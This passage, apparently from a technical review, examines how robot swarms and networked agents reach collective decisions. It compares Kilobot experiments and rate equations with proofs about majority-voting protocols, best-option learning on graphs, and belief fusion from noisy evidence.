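The grid theorem similarly requires the walkers to start at random sites, a condition Musco and colleagues call critical. A walker samples only the area around its starting point, so if the others were gathered in one corner, it would learn about its own surroundings rather than the whole grid. After a random start, random walking keeps the walkers evenly spread because meetings don't affect their movement.

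Opinions are harder, because agents change them when they meet. Neighbours copy each other, so even opinions that start out scattered will form patches. In the voter model, the simplest case, agents sit at fixed sites and occasionally copy a random neighbour. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), the average time to consensus among $N$ agents grows like $N$ on a complete network and in three or more dimensions, like $N\ln N$ on a two-dimensional lattice, and like $N^2$ on a line. Dimension matters here for the same reason as before. An opinion's trail back through the agents that passed it on is a random walk, and two agents are certain to agree if their trails meet. The time to consensus therefore depends on how long random walkers take to meet.

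The slowdown in two dimensions is again only a logarithmic factor, which is encouraging for robots on a floor. But this result assumes that voters stay fixed on a lattice, while robots move, and a robot's opinion may affect where it goes.

### A hundred robots choose a site

Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, tested a rate equation on 100 real robots called Kilobots. Each is 3.3 centimetres wide, moves on vibrating legs at about a centimetre per second, and exchanges infrared messages over 10 to 20 centimetres. The robots started in a central "nest" one metre square, with a site at either end. Site A was twice as good as site B, and beacons under the floor transmitted the sites' qualities ($\rho_A=1$ and $\rho_B=0.5$) to visiting robots.

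At any time, each robot favours one site. It travels to that site, measures its quality, returns to the nest and wanders while broadcasting its opinion. It broadcasts for longer if the site is better, for an average of $\rho g$ with $g=8.4$ minutes. In its last three seconds in the nest, it listens to its neighbours, adds its own opinion to theirs and adopts the majority view, keeping its old opinion if there is a tie. Then it leaves for the site it now favours.

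The rate equations follow the share of robots broadcasting for each site, $d_A$ and $d_B$, and the share away exploring each site, $e_A$ and $e_B$. For A they are

$$\frac{d}{dt}d_A=\sigma e_A-\alpha d_A,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}e_A=p_{AA}\,\alpha d_A+p_{BA}\,\beta d_B-\sigma e_A,$$

and the pair for B swaps the roles. Robots stop broadcasting at rates $\alpha=1/(\rho_A g)$ and $\beta=1/(\rho_B g)$, and return from exploring at rate $\sigma$. The average trip took 6.06 minutes in the experiments, so $\sigma$ is one over that. The symbol $p_{BA}$ stands for the chance that a supporter of B switches to A after listening, and $p_{AA}$ for the chance that a supporter of A stays with A.

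Under the well-stirred assumption, the model treats every neighbour as an independent draw from all the robots broadcasting in the nest, so each neighbour favours A with probability $p_A=d_A/(d_A+d_B)$. A supporter of A with two neighbours then switches to B with probability $(1-p_A)^2$. For larger groups, the switching probability comes from the binomial distribution, as in Parker's quorum test.

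The equations have two stable outcomes, everyone for A or everyone for B, with a tipping point between them. If robots decide in groups of three, counting themselves, the tipping point is where A's supporters make up one third of the broadcasting robots. With groups of nine, it is about 41%. Larger groups decide faster but are more likely to choose wrongly, because A needs more early support to win.

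Valentini and colleagues varied the group size by capping groups at either 5 or 25 opinions, which gave average groups of 4.4 and 8.6. They ran each version ten times for 90 minutes, starting from an even split. The robots passed a 90% majority for A after about 70 minutes with the smaller groups and 60 with the larger, so group size affected speed in the predicted direction. Every run ended with a large majority for A, which agrees with the equations, but this is an easy test of their accuracy because an even split is well above the tipping point.

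### Three times too slow

The model ran much faster than the robots. With groups of nine, a numerical solution of the equations reaches 90% after roughly 16 minutes, whereas the robots took about an hour. *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016), the fuller journal account, aligns the two curves by replacing the model's time $t$ with $3t+g$. (The 2015 paper prints $3(t+g)$, which would put the 90% mark at over 70 minutes, a worse fit.) The $g$ is needed because the robots began without having measured either site and spent their first stay in the nest broadcasting for both equally. The factor of three needs more explanation.

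Valentini and colleagues list several possible causes in the 2015 paper, and one can rule most of them out with the published numbers:

- The small number of robots is not the cause. The journal account also simulates exactly 100 well-stirred agents, random fluctuations included, and this model fits the robots only after the same stretching of time.
- Varying group sizes are probably not the cause either. Halving the average group cost the robots only ten minutes, so fluctuations around the average are unlikely to cost forty.
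- Slow robots explain why the decision took an hour in absolute terms, but not why it took three times as long as predicted, because the equations already use the measured travel time. They imply between six and nine decisions per robot in 90 minutes, depending on which site it favours. The real robots averaged just under seven.

The robots made decisions about as often as the model assumes, but each decision changed the balance of opinion less. This would be expected if robots mostly heard from others who already agreed with them. In the journal account, Valentini and colleagues conjecture that the robots got in each other's way and that this partly broke the well-mixed assumption. They don't report measuring how clustered the opinions were, so this is the most likely explanation but hasn't been established.

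The task encourages robots with the same opinion to cluster. Supporters of A return to the nest from A's side and supporters of B from the other, so a robot that fails to cross the nest before it listens will hear too much of its own opinion. A supporter of B broadcasts for 250 seconds on average, long enough for a Kilobot to travel 2.5 metres at most. If its straight runs averaged 10 centimetres, with a random turn after each, it would typically end up about 70 centimetres from where it started, which is less than the width of the nest. The robots drew their broadcasting times from an exponential distribution, so about two in five stays would have been less than half the average length.

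Valentini and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this risk. Returning robots headed for the middle of the nest before they began to wander, and robots that strayed to the border turned back. Random broadcasting times stopped the robots from moving in step, because moving in step would have let opinions separate. The team tried values of $g$ from 300 to 500 seconds and picked the longest after judging the mixing by eye. In their view, poor mixing mostly slows a decision and leaves the swarm permanently split between two opinions only in extreme cases. The experiment supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, since they chose the settings to avoid such a split.

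Some departures were unrelated to which robots met. The swarm almost never reached 100% agreement, because a few robots had flat batteries, stuck motors or poor calibration and couldn't get to the places where they might have changed their opinions. Kilobots can't sense walls and may pile up against them, so the arena floor was slightly concave to draw them back towards the centre.

Physical crowding can hurt a swarm's performance even when its opinions are well mixed. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) separates the two effects in simulations of robots that vote on the main colour of a floor. When the robots were points that could pass through each other, adding more improved the group's performance until it levelled off, as the theory of majority voting predicts. But when the robots had to stop and turn to avoid collisions, performance eventually fell as more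 joined. A rate equation written in shares of the population has no term for this decline, because the shares can be the same for 50 robots as for 500.

### Moving robots, frozen robots and better equations

Comparing moving robots with frozen ones is a direct way to find out what movement contributes. In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) put up to 35 Kilobots in a round arena 40 centimetres across and had them choose between two sites of quality 7 and 10. An undecided robot either discovered a site for itself or copied the robots around it, and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determined how much it relied on copying. March-Pons and colleagues compared these moving robots with a model in which every robot communicates with every other, and with simulated robots frozen at random positions that could communicate only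 with those within range.

With 35 robots and a range of 7 centimetres, the moving robots came close to the fully connected model, though differences appeared once $\lambda$ passed about 0.5. When the worse site was also easier to discover, stationary robots needed much more copying before the better site had twice the support of the worse. Some groups of real robots failed in the same way, because neighbouring robots could settle on the worse site and receive little information from robots elsewhere.

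Movement helped most when robots were few. March-Pons and colleagues measured the range at which the robots' contacts first join into one large network, and found it was about 6.5 centimetres in a snapshot but only 3.75 centimetres when counting all the contacts a robot makes in eight seconds of moving. Moving groups therefore agreed more strongly than frozen groups of the same size. The smallest groups never reached the two-to-one majority, but support for the better site rose with group size and levelled off near the fully connected prediction at around 30 robots.

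The good match at 35 robots is weaker evidence for mixing than it looks, because even the frozen robots were mostly connected at a range of 7 centimetres in an arena less than six times that wide. The match shows that robots can do nearly as well as a fully connected group on this task, which is less demanding than having random partners.

The best recent test of rate equations is *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025). It compared two rules for updating a robot's opinion, using 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles and 50 simulated runs for each setting. In "direct switching", a robot copies a random neighbour's opinion. In "cross-inhibition", a robot that receives the opposite opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a new one. In a share $\eta$ of updates, the robot used the colour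 of the tile beneath it instead of its teammates' opinions.

The equations predict that direct switching performs poorly with this outside information. When two options are nearly equal, copying hardly favours either, so even a little outside information can hold the group close to an even split. Under cross-inhibition, the larger camp suppresses the smaller one, which maintains a majority. The robots behaved as predicted. With the worse option rated at 92% of the better one, direct switching gave a stable majority only for $\eta$ up to about 5%. With the worse option rated at 82%, the limit was about 10%. Cross-inhibition kept a clear majority up to about 40% if tile readings made a robot undecided, and up to about 17% if they made it switch.

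Zakir and colleagues compared two sets of rate equations with simulated robots. The basic set matched the simulations only in general shape, while the second, which added the time robots spend exploring and broadcasting, matched them closely. Both sets assume a well-stirred population, so the basic set's errors came mainly from omitting this time, not from poor mixing. The physical robots followed the same trends, with small deviations near full consensus that Zakir and colleagues attribute to robots trapped at the walls.

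This result supports the well-stirred assumption better than the 2015 experiment did, probably partly because of the task. Tiles of both colours covered the whole floor, so a robot's opinion didn't send it to one end of the arena. The comparison also concerns the swarm's final state, which the 2015 equations predicted correctly too. Most of the results on speed come from simulations that pick partners at random from the whole population, so they can't show whether real robots would again take three times as long.

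## Majority voting and best-option learning on fixed networks

In the Kilobot experiments of Zakir and colleagues, robots kept a clear majority more easily when a robot that heard the opposite opinion became undecided instead of switching at once. Computer scientists had already studied almost the same rule on fixed networks, where one can prove which predictions of the well-stirred assumption are correct instead of inferring this from a few dozen runs. The rule is fast and accurate on the complete network but can fail badly on others. By contrast, the rate equations of a similar rule for learning the best of several options hold on many networks that are far from complete.

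### Adding an undecided state

In majority voting, every agent starts with opinion 0 or 1, and the population should agree on whichever had more supporters at the start. If agents copy each other on a complete network, as in the voter model, the probability that they agree on the wrong opinion equals the minority's initial share (restated in Perron, Vasudevan and Vojnovic, 2009, *Using Three States for Binary Consensus on Complete Graphs*). With a 60:40 split, the population therefore agrees on the wrong opinion 40% of the time, however many agents there are.

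Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat (2008), in *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, analyse a rule with a third state, "undecided". (Work on learning from noisy evidence uses a related rule with three truth values.) Each meeting has an initiator and a responder, and only the responder can change:

| Initiator | Responder before | Responder after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | undecided |
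| 0 | 1 | undecided |
| 1 | undecided | 1 |
| 0 | undecided | 0 |

All other meetings have no effect. Let $x$, $y$ and $b$ be the shares of agents with opinion 1, with opinion 0 and undecided, and let one unit of time be $N$ meetings, so that each agent is the responder once per unit on average. On the complete network, a responder is undecided with probability $b$ and meets an initiator with opinion 1 with probability $x$, so opinion 1 gains supporters at rate $xb$. It loses them at rate $xy$, when they respond to an initiator with opinion 0. The rate equations are

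$$\frac{dx}{dt}=xb-xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=yb-xy,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=2xy-b(x+y).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt}=b\,(x-y).$$

Meetings between agents with opposite opinions shrink both camps equally, so they don't change the lead. The lead grows only because undecided agents are more likely to meet a supporter of the larger camp. In a near-tie, about a third of the agents are soon undecided, and the lead then grows by a factor of $e$ every three units of time.

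Exponential growth makes consensus fast. Angluin and colleagues prove that the population reaches it within order $N\log N$ meetings with high probability (the chance of an exception shrinks to zero as $N$ grows). Copying takes order $N^2$ meetings. The constant in their proof is in the thousands, but in simulations of 100 to 100,000 agents, an even split took about $3\ln N$ meetings per agent to resolve, or about 1,400 meetings in total for 100 agents.

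They also prove that the initial majority wins with high probability if its lead is well above $\sqrt N\log N$ agents. The proof compares the lead with a fair random walk, which rarely strays further than about $\sqrt N\log N$ from its start in $N\log N$ steps. The real lead is at least as likely to survive, because any bias favours the majority.

Perron and colleagues show that the chance of error falls exponentially with $N$ for a given split. On the complete network it even has a simple exact form. If $X$ agents start with the majority opinion and $Y$ with the other, the minority wins with probability

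$$h(X,Y)=\frac{1}{2^{X+Y-1}}\sum_{i=X}^{X+Y-1}\binom{X+Y-1}{i},$$

which is the chance of at least $X$ heads in $X+Y-1$ fair coin flips. To check this, note that a meeting of opposite opinions is equally likely to cost either camp a member, and that $h(X,Y)$ is indeed the average of $h(X-1,Y)$ and $h(X,Y-1)$. An undecided agent joins the camps with probabilities proportional to $X$ and $Y$, and the matching average of $h(X+1,Y)$ and $h(X,Y+1)$ is again $h(X,Y)$.

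| Agents, split 60:40 | Wrong result, copying | Wrong result, three states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 40% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 40% | about 1 in 9 billion |

The rule's error rate depends on the initial lead divided by $\sqrt N$. In a large population, the rule errs about 16% of the time when this ratio is one, 2.3% when it is two and 0.1% when it is three. The square root of $N$ also limits how many agents misreporting their state the rule can tolerate. Angluin and colleagues prove that if the number of such agents is small compared with $\sqrt N$, most of the others still settle on the right answer quickly, provided that the initial lead is somewhat larger than $\sqrt N$.

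The most recent theory of this rule still assumes a complete network. *Undecided State Dynamics with Many Opinions* (Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any number of opinions, $m$, and shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, consensus takes at most order $mN$ or $N^{1.5}$ meetings, whichever is smaller.

### A small minority that wins

In *Determining Majority in Networks with Local Interactions and very Small Local Memory*, Mertzios, Nikoletseas and colleagues (2014) analysed the same three-state rule mathematically on other networks and found some on which a tiny minority nearly always wins. Their example is the "lollipop", a clique (a group of agents all linked to one another) with a long line of agents attached to one of its members.

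In an example network, a clique of 30 agents is joined to a line of 1,000 through one clique member, the junction. The junction and the whole line have opinion 1, and the other 29 clique members have opinion 0. With this split of 1,001 to 29, the rate equations predict that opinion 1 will win quickly.

The junction has 29 neighbours with opinion 0 and one with opinion 1, so it soon becomes undecided and then adopts 0. Only one link on the line then joins agents with opposite opinions. Each of the two is equally likely to be the initiator, and the one that responds becomes undecided. It then has one neighbour with opinion 0 and one with opinion 1, and each is equally likely to recruit it. The border between the two opinions is therefore equally likely to move forwards or backwards, no matter how many agents hold each opinion elsewhere.

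The three-state rule loses its advantage at the border between opinions because an undecided agent there can learn only from its two neighbours, whereas on the complete network it takes its next opinion from a random member of the population. Draief and Vojnović (2012), in *Convergence Speed of Binary Interval Consensus*, report that on a plain line the third state brings no improvement over copying.

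Mertzios and colleagues calculate that opinion 0, starting from one end of a line of $m$ agents, takes over the whole line with probability $1/(2(m-1))$. Here $m$ is 1,001, counting the junction, so the chance is 1 in 2,000. Most attempts fail, and the border between the opinions returns to the junction. The junction's 29 other neighbours then convert it back to opinion 0, and a new attempt begins.

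To win, opinion 1 must take over the clique starting from a single agent. In an isolated clique, the coin-flip formula gives this a probability of $1/2^{29}$, or about 1 in 500 million. The link to the line changes this figure too little to affect the outcome. Opinion 0 needs a few thousand attempts to win, compared with hundreds of millions for opinion 1, so the 29 agents almost always win.

In the general theorem, a clique of $100\ln N$ agents is enough for the minority to win with high probability as $N$ grows, so nearly the entire population can start with the losing opinion. Mertzios and colleagues attribute this to the rule's robustness on a clique. They prove that a minority of less than one seventh of a complete network has an exponentially small chance of winning, and they conjecture the same for any fixed share below one half. The coin-flip formula confirms the conjecture.

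Where opinions start matters as much as the shape of the network. Mertzios and colleagues show that if the agents who start with each opinion are chosen at random, the majority wins with probability at least one half on any connected network. This rules out the failure on the lollipop graph, but it is otherwise a weak guarantee, since choosing the winner by coin flip would meet it too.

### Two groups that cannot agree

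The same robustness can make consensus very slow. Mertzios and colleagues consider two cliques joined by a single link, where all agents in one clique hold opinion 1 and all agents in the other hold opinion 0. They prove that the expected time to consensus grows exponentially with the size of the smaller clique.

Suppose the 60 agents in one clique hold one opinion and the 40 in the other clique hold the opposing one. On a complete network, they would reach consensus after about a thousand meetings, with a 2.2% chance of error. Here the larger group can influence the smaller one only through the joining link. A single convert in the clique of 40 has a probability of about $1/2^{39}$, or 1 in 550 billion, of converting the other 39. The scheduler draws the joining link only once in 2,551 meetings, and most of those meetings produce an undecided agent that its own clique soon converts back.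 The expected time to consensus is well over $10^{14}$ meetings.

A rate equation that uses shares of the whole population cannot represent this deadlock. In such an equation, if 60% of decided agents support opinion 1, the next opinion an undecided agent adopts has a 60% chance of being opinion 1. But an undecided agent in the smaller clique has 39 neighbours with opinion 0 and at most one with opinion 1.

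### A fourth state for certainty

Mertzios and colleagues prove that no three-state rule finds the correct majority on every network for every size of lead. With three states and two possible answers, one answer must correspond to a single state, say $q$ for "1 had the majority". Five agents can all end up in $q$ whether three or four of them started as supporters of 1, and their states then no longer show how large the lead was. If there are also two supporters of 0 who have not yet met anyone, 0 has a four-to-three majority in the first case and 1 has one in the second. The seven agents are in identical states in both cases, so any answer they reach from there is wrong in one of them.

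A fourth state solves the problem. In the rule of Mertzios and colleagues, every agent has an opinion and may also hold a token, which they call an "ambassador". At the start every agent holds one. The rule has three parts:

- When two token holders with opposite opinions meet, both lose their tokens but keep their opinions.
- When a token holder meets an agent without a token, the token moves to that agent, who adopts the opinion that comes with it.
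- All other meetings have no effect.

Tokens disappear only in opposite pairs, so the difference between the two kinds always equals the initial lead. On a connected network, the tokens move around until the minority has none left. The remaining tokens then spread the majority's opinion to every agent, even if the initial lead was a single agent. On the lollipop, the 29 tokens for opinion 0 would eventually meet and cancel 29 of the 1,001 for opinion 1, and the other 972 would spread opinion 1 to every agent.

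Mertzios and colleagues believed this was the first such rule for arbitrary networks, but Draief and Vojnović describe an equivalent one that Bénézit, Thiran and Vetterli published in 2009.

Certainty costs time. On a general connected network, Mertzios and colleagues bound the expected number of meetings by order $N^6$. This comes from multiplying the number of pairs of tokens to cancel, the time that two wandering tokens may need to find each other and the number of links the scheduler chooses from, so it is probably very pessimistic for most networks. On the complete network the bound is of order

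$$\frac{N^2\ln N}{\text{initial lead}}.$$

For 100 agents split 60:40, their calculation gives an average of at most about 2,000 meetings, comparable to the three-state rule. For a 51:49 split, this upper limit rises to 16,000, while the three-state rule would finish in about 1,400 meetings but choose the minority 42% of the time.

Draief and Vojnović give a bound that takes more account of the network. It depends on how long a wandering minority token could take to meet one of the majority's surviving tokens if those were in the worst possible places. A large lead therefore speeds up the process on any network, because it leaves more majority tokens to meet, while bottlenecks slow it down, but neither affects which opinion wins.

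### Learning the best option with almost no memory

Su, Zubeldia and Lynch (2019), in *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory*, study a different task, in which agents try to learn the best of $K$ options. Option $k$ gives a reward with probability $p_k$ each time an agent tries it, and option 1 is the best. Each agent can remember only which option it currently prefers, if any, and not its past rewards. Cover and Hellman had earlier shown that an isolated agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot reliably learn the best option, so the agents have to rely on each other.

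Agents update at random moments, $\lambda$ times per unit of time on average. An agent with a preference asks a random neighbour what it prefers and tries that option once. If the option yields a reward, the agent adopts it, and otherwise it keeps its old preference. An agent without a preference does the same, except that with probability $\mu$ it tries a random option instead of asking. If the neighbour has no preference, nothing happens.

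Let $y_k$ be the share of agents who prefer option $k$, and $y_0$ the share with no preference. Su and colleagues obtain the equations

$$\frac{dy_0}{dt}=-\lambda y_0\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\left(\frac{\mu}{K}+(1-\mu)y_j\right),$$

$$\frac{dy_k}{dt}=\lambda y_0p_k\left(\frac{\mu}{K}+(1-\mu)y_k\right)+\lambda y_k\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_k-p_j)\,y_j.$$

The first term in the second equation counts agents without a preference who adopt option $k$, either through their own trial or on a neighbour's advice. The second counts agents who switch between options. With two options and no undecided agents left, all that remains is

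$$\frac{dy_1}{dt}=\lambda(p_1-p_2)\,y_1y_2,$$

which has the same form as Parker's equation for robots that recruit each other to building sites. Here the better option spreads faster because it passes its trial more often. If the options pay 80% and 40% of the time and $\lambda=1$, an even split turns into 99% support for the better option after 11.5 units of time.

### Why the network drops out

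These equations do not include the number of links. Su and colleagues prove that the equations hold in the limit of large $N$ on any sequence of networks whose minimum degree grows without bound, provided that the agents' starting preferences are drawn independently from one distribution. The degree may grow very slowly. For example, if a million agents have 14 neighbours each (roughly the natural logarithm of a million), the network has 7 million of its 500 billion possible links.

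When an agent asks for advice on the complete network, its chance of hearing about option $k$ is the share of the whole population that prefers $k$. On any other network, it is the share of the agent's neighbours that prefers $k$. The two shares are nearly equal if the agent has many neighbours and their preferences are independent draws from the same distribution. These conditions hold at the start by assumption, so it remains to show that the shares stay nearly equal as the agents meet.

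Meetings create dependence, but slowly when agents have many neighbours. An agent that asks for advice ten times has a 4% chance of asking any neighbour more than once if it has 1,000 neighbours, but is almost certain to do so if it has ten. Two neighbours' preferences can also trace back to the same third agent, but this is rare too over a short time if every agent has many neighbours.

Su and colleagues turn this into a proof by giving each agent an imaginary twin. The twin has the same starting preference, updates at the same moments and uses the same random numbers, but it takes advice from a random draw with the right probabilities instead of from a neighbour. The twins are fully independent of one another. Up to time $T$, the expected squared difference between any agent and its twin, at its largest, is at most

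$$\frac{16(4+\lambda)\lambda K(K+1)T}{\sqrt{D}}\;e^{48(4+\lambda)\lambda(K+1)T},$$

where $D$ is the minimum degree. For any fixed $T$ this goes to zero as $D$ grows, so the agents become independent too, and the law of large numbers gives the equations.

The theorem's bound is too loose to be of much use for any network one could build. With two options, $\lambda=1$ and $T=1$, which is long enough for one update per agent, the bound falls below 1 only if $D$ has more than 600 digits. The true error is surely much smaller. In a simulation with 200 agents, Su and colleagues find that the shares follow the equations closely until the best option has won. The proof doesn't establish how many neighbours are enough in practice, so that has to be tested in simulations.

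### Where the equations stop holding

The exponential factor in the bound also explains why the theorem covers only a fixed length of time. Small differences between an agent and its twin affect the advice that others receive, so they can grow. Su and colleagues give the example of a population divided into many separate cliques, whose size grows extremely slowly with $N$. The equations give the right population shares over any fixed time, and they predict that support for the best option approaches 100%. But with so many small cliques, some will almost certainly settle on a worse option and keep it forever, which prevents unanimity.

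A bad starting arrangement can break the equations straight away. Put 1,000 agents on a ring, with the 500 supporters of the better option all next to each other. Only two links join agents with different preferences, so with the same rewards as before the better option gains an average of 0.4 agents per unit of time. It takes about 1,225 units to reach 99%, not 11.5. (Su and colleagues give gains and losses twice as fast, which overlooks that an agent at the border asks its like-minded neighbour half the time.)

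Su and colleagues leave open whether the equations for the shares need the minimum degree to grow. The ring shows that some such condition is necessary, even with random starting preferences. Let $q$ be the share of links that join supporters of different options. On a ring with two options, support for the better one grows at an average rate of $\lambda(p_1-p_2)\,q/2$. If 10% of agents prefer it at the start, $q$ begins at about 18%. Under the equations, $q$ would rise to 50% as support became equal. On a ring $q$ can never rise, because an agent that copies a neighbour can only shift or remove a boundary between groups with different preferences. Reaching equal support therefore takes at least twice as long as the equations predict.

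The final outcome is much less sensitive to the network than the speed is. Su and colleagues prove that on any connected network in which all degrees are equal, the best option wins with probability at least

$$1-\left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)^{n_1},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of agents who prefer it at the start and $p_2$ belongs to the second-best option. With rewards of 80% and 40%, 20 initial supporters bring the risk of failure below one in a million, on a ring as well as on the complete network. The reason is that equal degrees make agents at both ends of a link equally likely to ask each other for advice. On every link between a supporter of the best option and a supporter of another, the best option is then at least $p_1/p_2$ times as likely to gain an agent as to lose one. The network determines how many such links there are, and hence the speed, but not the odds on each. If degrees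 were unequal, agents with few neighbours would consult each of them more often, and this could tilt the odds on some links the other way.

### What each proof needs from the network

| Result | Network | Starting opinions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state majority (Angluin and colleagues) | Complete | Lead well above $\sqrt N\log N$ | Majority very probably wins in order $N\log N$ meetings |
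| Four-state majority (Mertzios and colleagues) | Connected | Any lead | Majority always wins, perhaps slowly |
| Best option wins (Su and colleagues) | Connected, equal degrees | Enough supporters of the best option | Best option very probably wins, perhaps slowly |
| Equations for the shares (Su and colleagues) | Minimum degree grows with $N$ | Independent draws from one distribution | Shares follow the equations for a fixed time |

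The three-state rule depends most on the network's structure because the only evidence about the majority is in the starting opinions, and some of that evidence is lost whenever two agents with opposite opinions meet. Once a clique has settled on the minority's opinion, interactions among its members cannot change it. The four-state rule's tokens preserve the exact lead, so the rule needs only a path between any two agents. In best-option learning, every trial provides new evidence, and a group that has settled on a worse option will still find the better one more rewarding when a neighbour suggests it.

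The equations for the shares don't even require a connected network, because large degrees and random starting opinions are enough. The twin argument would probably work for the three-state rule on networks with nearly equal degrees, since its agents also respond to one random neighbour at a time. Two large cliques joined by a link have large degrees, so their deadlock comes from how the opinions are arranged. If 600 supporters of opinion 1 and 400 of opinion 0 are placed at random in two cliques of 500, each clique gets a split of roughly 300 to 200, and both will almost certainly choose opinion 1. Random placement would not make the equations reliable on the lollipop's line, where agents have at most two neighbours each.

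## Learning the state of the world from noisy evidence

Michael Crosscombe and Jonathan Lawry study a task that falls between majority voting and best-option learning, in which agents collect evidence only while they are unsure. They test the well-stirred assumption by comparing the complete network with networks that have fewer links. In their simulations the complete network reached agreement fastest, but it was often less accurate than networks with a small fraction of its links.

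### Beliefs with three values

The agents have to find out which of $n$ propositions about their surroundings are true, such as "there is a fire at location 7". An agent's belief about each proposition is 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½ (unknown). Every agent starts with ½ for every proposition and then learns in two ways.

One way an agent learns is by observing the world. It picks a proposition at random from those it is uncertain about and makes an observation, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the 2021 simulations, each agent obtains evidence at each time step with probability $r$, called the evidence rate. An agent that is certain about every proposition stops making observations.

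The other way is to fuse beliefs with a partner. The two agents go through the propositions one by one, combine their values as follows, and both adopt the result:

| Agent's belief | Partner believes 0 | Partner believes ½ | Partner believes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

When two agents meet, a certain belief replaces an uncertain one, and opposite beliefs both become uncertain. For a single proposition, this is the three-state majority rule, except that both agents update instead of one.

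Crosscombe and Lawry measure performance by the average error. With $N$ agents, where $B_j(p_i)$ is agent $j$'s belief about proposition $p_i$ and $S(p_i)$ is the truth, it is

$$\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|B_j(p_i)-S(p_i)\right|.$$

A false belief counts as an error of 1 and an uncertain one as ½. Agents who never communicate look at each proposition once and then stop, so their average error ends up at about $\epsilon$. Communication is useful only if it brings the error below that.

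### Two agents who disagree

Suppose there is a fire at location 7 and $\epsilon=0.2$. Agent A has seen the fire, and agent B has looked and missed it. When they fuse their beliefs, both become uncertain. The pair loses a correct belief but also a false one, and both agents now go back for another look.

Suppose each agent gets a new observation before they meet again. Both are right with probability 64% and both wrong with probability 4%. In the remaining 32% of cases they disagree again and repeat the process. They therefore end up agreeing on the truth with probability $0.64/0.68$, or about 94%. Getting new observations whenever they disagree cuts their chance of error from 20% to about 6%.

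Now suppose they meet as soon as one of them has looked. The other adopts its partner's belief, becomes certain and never looks for itself. The pair is then wrong 20% of the time, just like a single agent. More generally, if $c$ is the chance that they meet before the second agent has looked, the chance that they end up agreeing on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{\epsilon\,[c+(1-c)\,\epsilon]}{\epsilon\,[c+(1-c)\,\epsilon]+(1-\epsilon)\,[c+(1-c)(1-\epsilon)]}.$$

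With $c=\tfrac12$ this is about 14%. So fusion corrects errors only to the extent that the partners have gathered evidence independently, and frequent meetings leave them less time to do so.

### A hundred agents, one fusion per step

The 2021 simulations had 100 agents and 100 propositions. Crosscombe and Lawry placed the agents on ring lattices with different numbers of links $k$ and rewiring probabilities $\rho$, and averaged 100 runs of at most 10,000 steps for each setting. At each step, the simulation drew one link at random, and the two agents it joined fused their beliefs.

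This is a good design for testing the well-stirred assumption because exactly one pair fuses per step on every network. The network therefore affects only the choice of partner, and a sparse network doesn't reduce the number of fusions.

Without noise, every network reached the truth. All observations are correct in that case, so agents never contradict each other and the network can affect only the speed. With noise, the complete network was still the fastest but often ended with a higher error. Crosscombe and Lawry also found that making a lattice more random made it less accurate. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $r=0.01$, the average errors were:

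| Links per agent | Regular lattice | Fully rewired network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=2$ | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.6 |
| $k=10$ | 0.027 | 0.162 | 6.0 |

(The paper describes the change for $k=10$ as a 600% increase. A sixfold rise is an increase of 500%.)

Limiting the number of links is therefore not enough to correct most of the error. An agent with ten links has about a tenth of the partners it would have on the complete network. If those ten are random, the population corrects less than a fifth of the error that isolated agents would make, compared with nearly nine tenths if they are the agent's nearest neighbours on the circle.

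The figures for $k=2$ are harder to interpret. Rewiring can break a plain ring into separate pieces, and agents in different pieces can't influence each other. The limit of 10,000 steps also probably cut short some of the runs on the ring. Because one pair fuses per step, the earlier results on the spread of news apply directly. One piece of news takes about 513 steps to reach all 100 agents on the complete network and 4,950 on the ring, so the limit is about 20 times the spreading time on the complete network but only twice that on the ring.

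An unfinished run still counts towards the average error. An error of 0.081 could mean that 8% of beliefs are false, or that 16% are undecided, with a value of ½, and none are false. The step limit therefore tends to make slow networks look worse than they are, which may be why the plain ring did worse than the lattice with $k=10$. It can't explain the errors of the complete network, which settles long before the limit. Separating the two kinds of error would require knowing how many runs had finished and what share of beliefs were still ½.

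### Premature agreement

The complete network's errors most likely come from premature agreement, in which a population settles on an answer before it has collected enough independent evidence. Agents stop looking once they are certain, so if everyone adopts the same wrong answer, nobody ever corrects it.

By a rough count, agreement may rest on very little evidence. With $r=0.01$, the 100 agents together make about one observation per step, so each of the 100 propositions gets a new observation about once every 100 steps. On the complete network, the first observation of a proposition could reach everyone in about 513 steps, and only about five more would arrive in that time. On the lattice with $k=10$, the same spread takes up to about 1,750 steps, which leaves time for 17 more, and on the ring there is time for nearly 50. These are upper limits, because later observations start their own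 patches of agreement, and the patches fill the lattice sooner. Still, they show why agents on a lattice can use more evidence before they agree. Observations spread through a random network with ten links per agent almost as fast as through the complete network, which fits the random network's high error.

That still leaves the question of why later evidence doesn't overturn a mistake. Take a large well-stirred population in which nearly everyone has the wrong answer, and let $e$ be the number of observations that an uncertain agent makes per meeting. If the agent meets somebody before it looks, it almost certainly adopts the wrong answer. If it looks first, it gets the right answer with probability $1-\epsilon$. Its overall chance of becoming right is

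$$\frac{e\,(1-\epsilon)}{1+e}.$$

An agent who has the right answer will soon meet one who has the wrong answer, and both become uncertain. The right answer then has two chances to survive, one with each agent. It can spread only if these produce more than one right agent on average. Setting twice the probability above greater than one gives

$$e>\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

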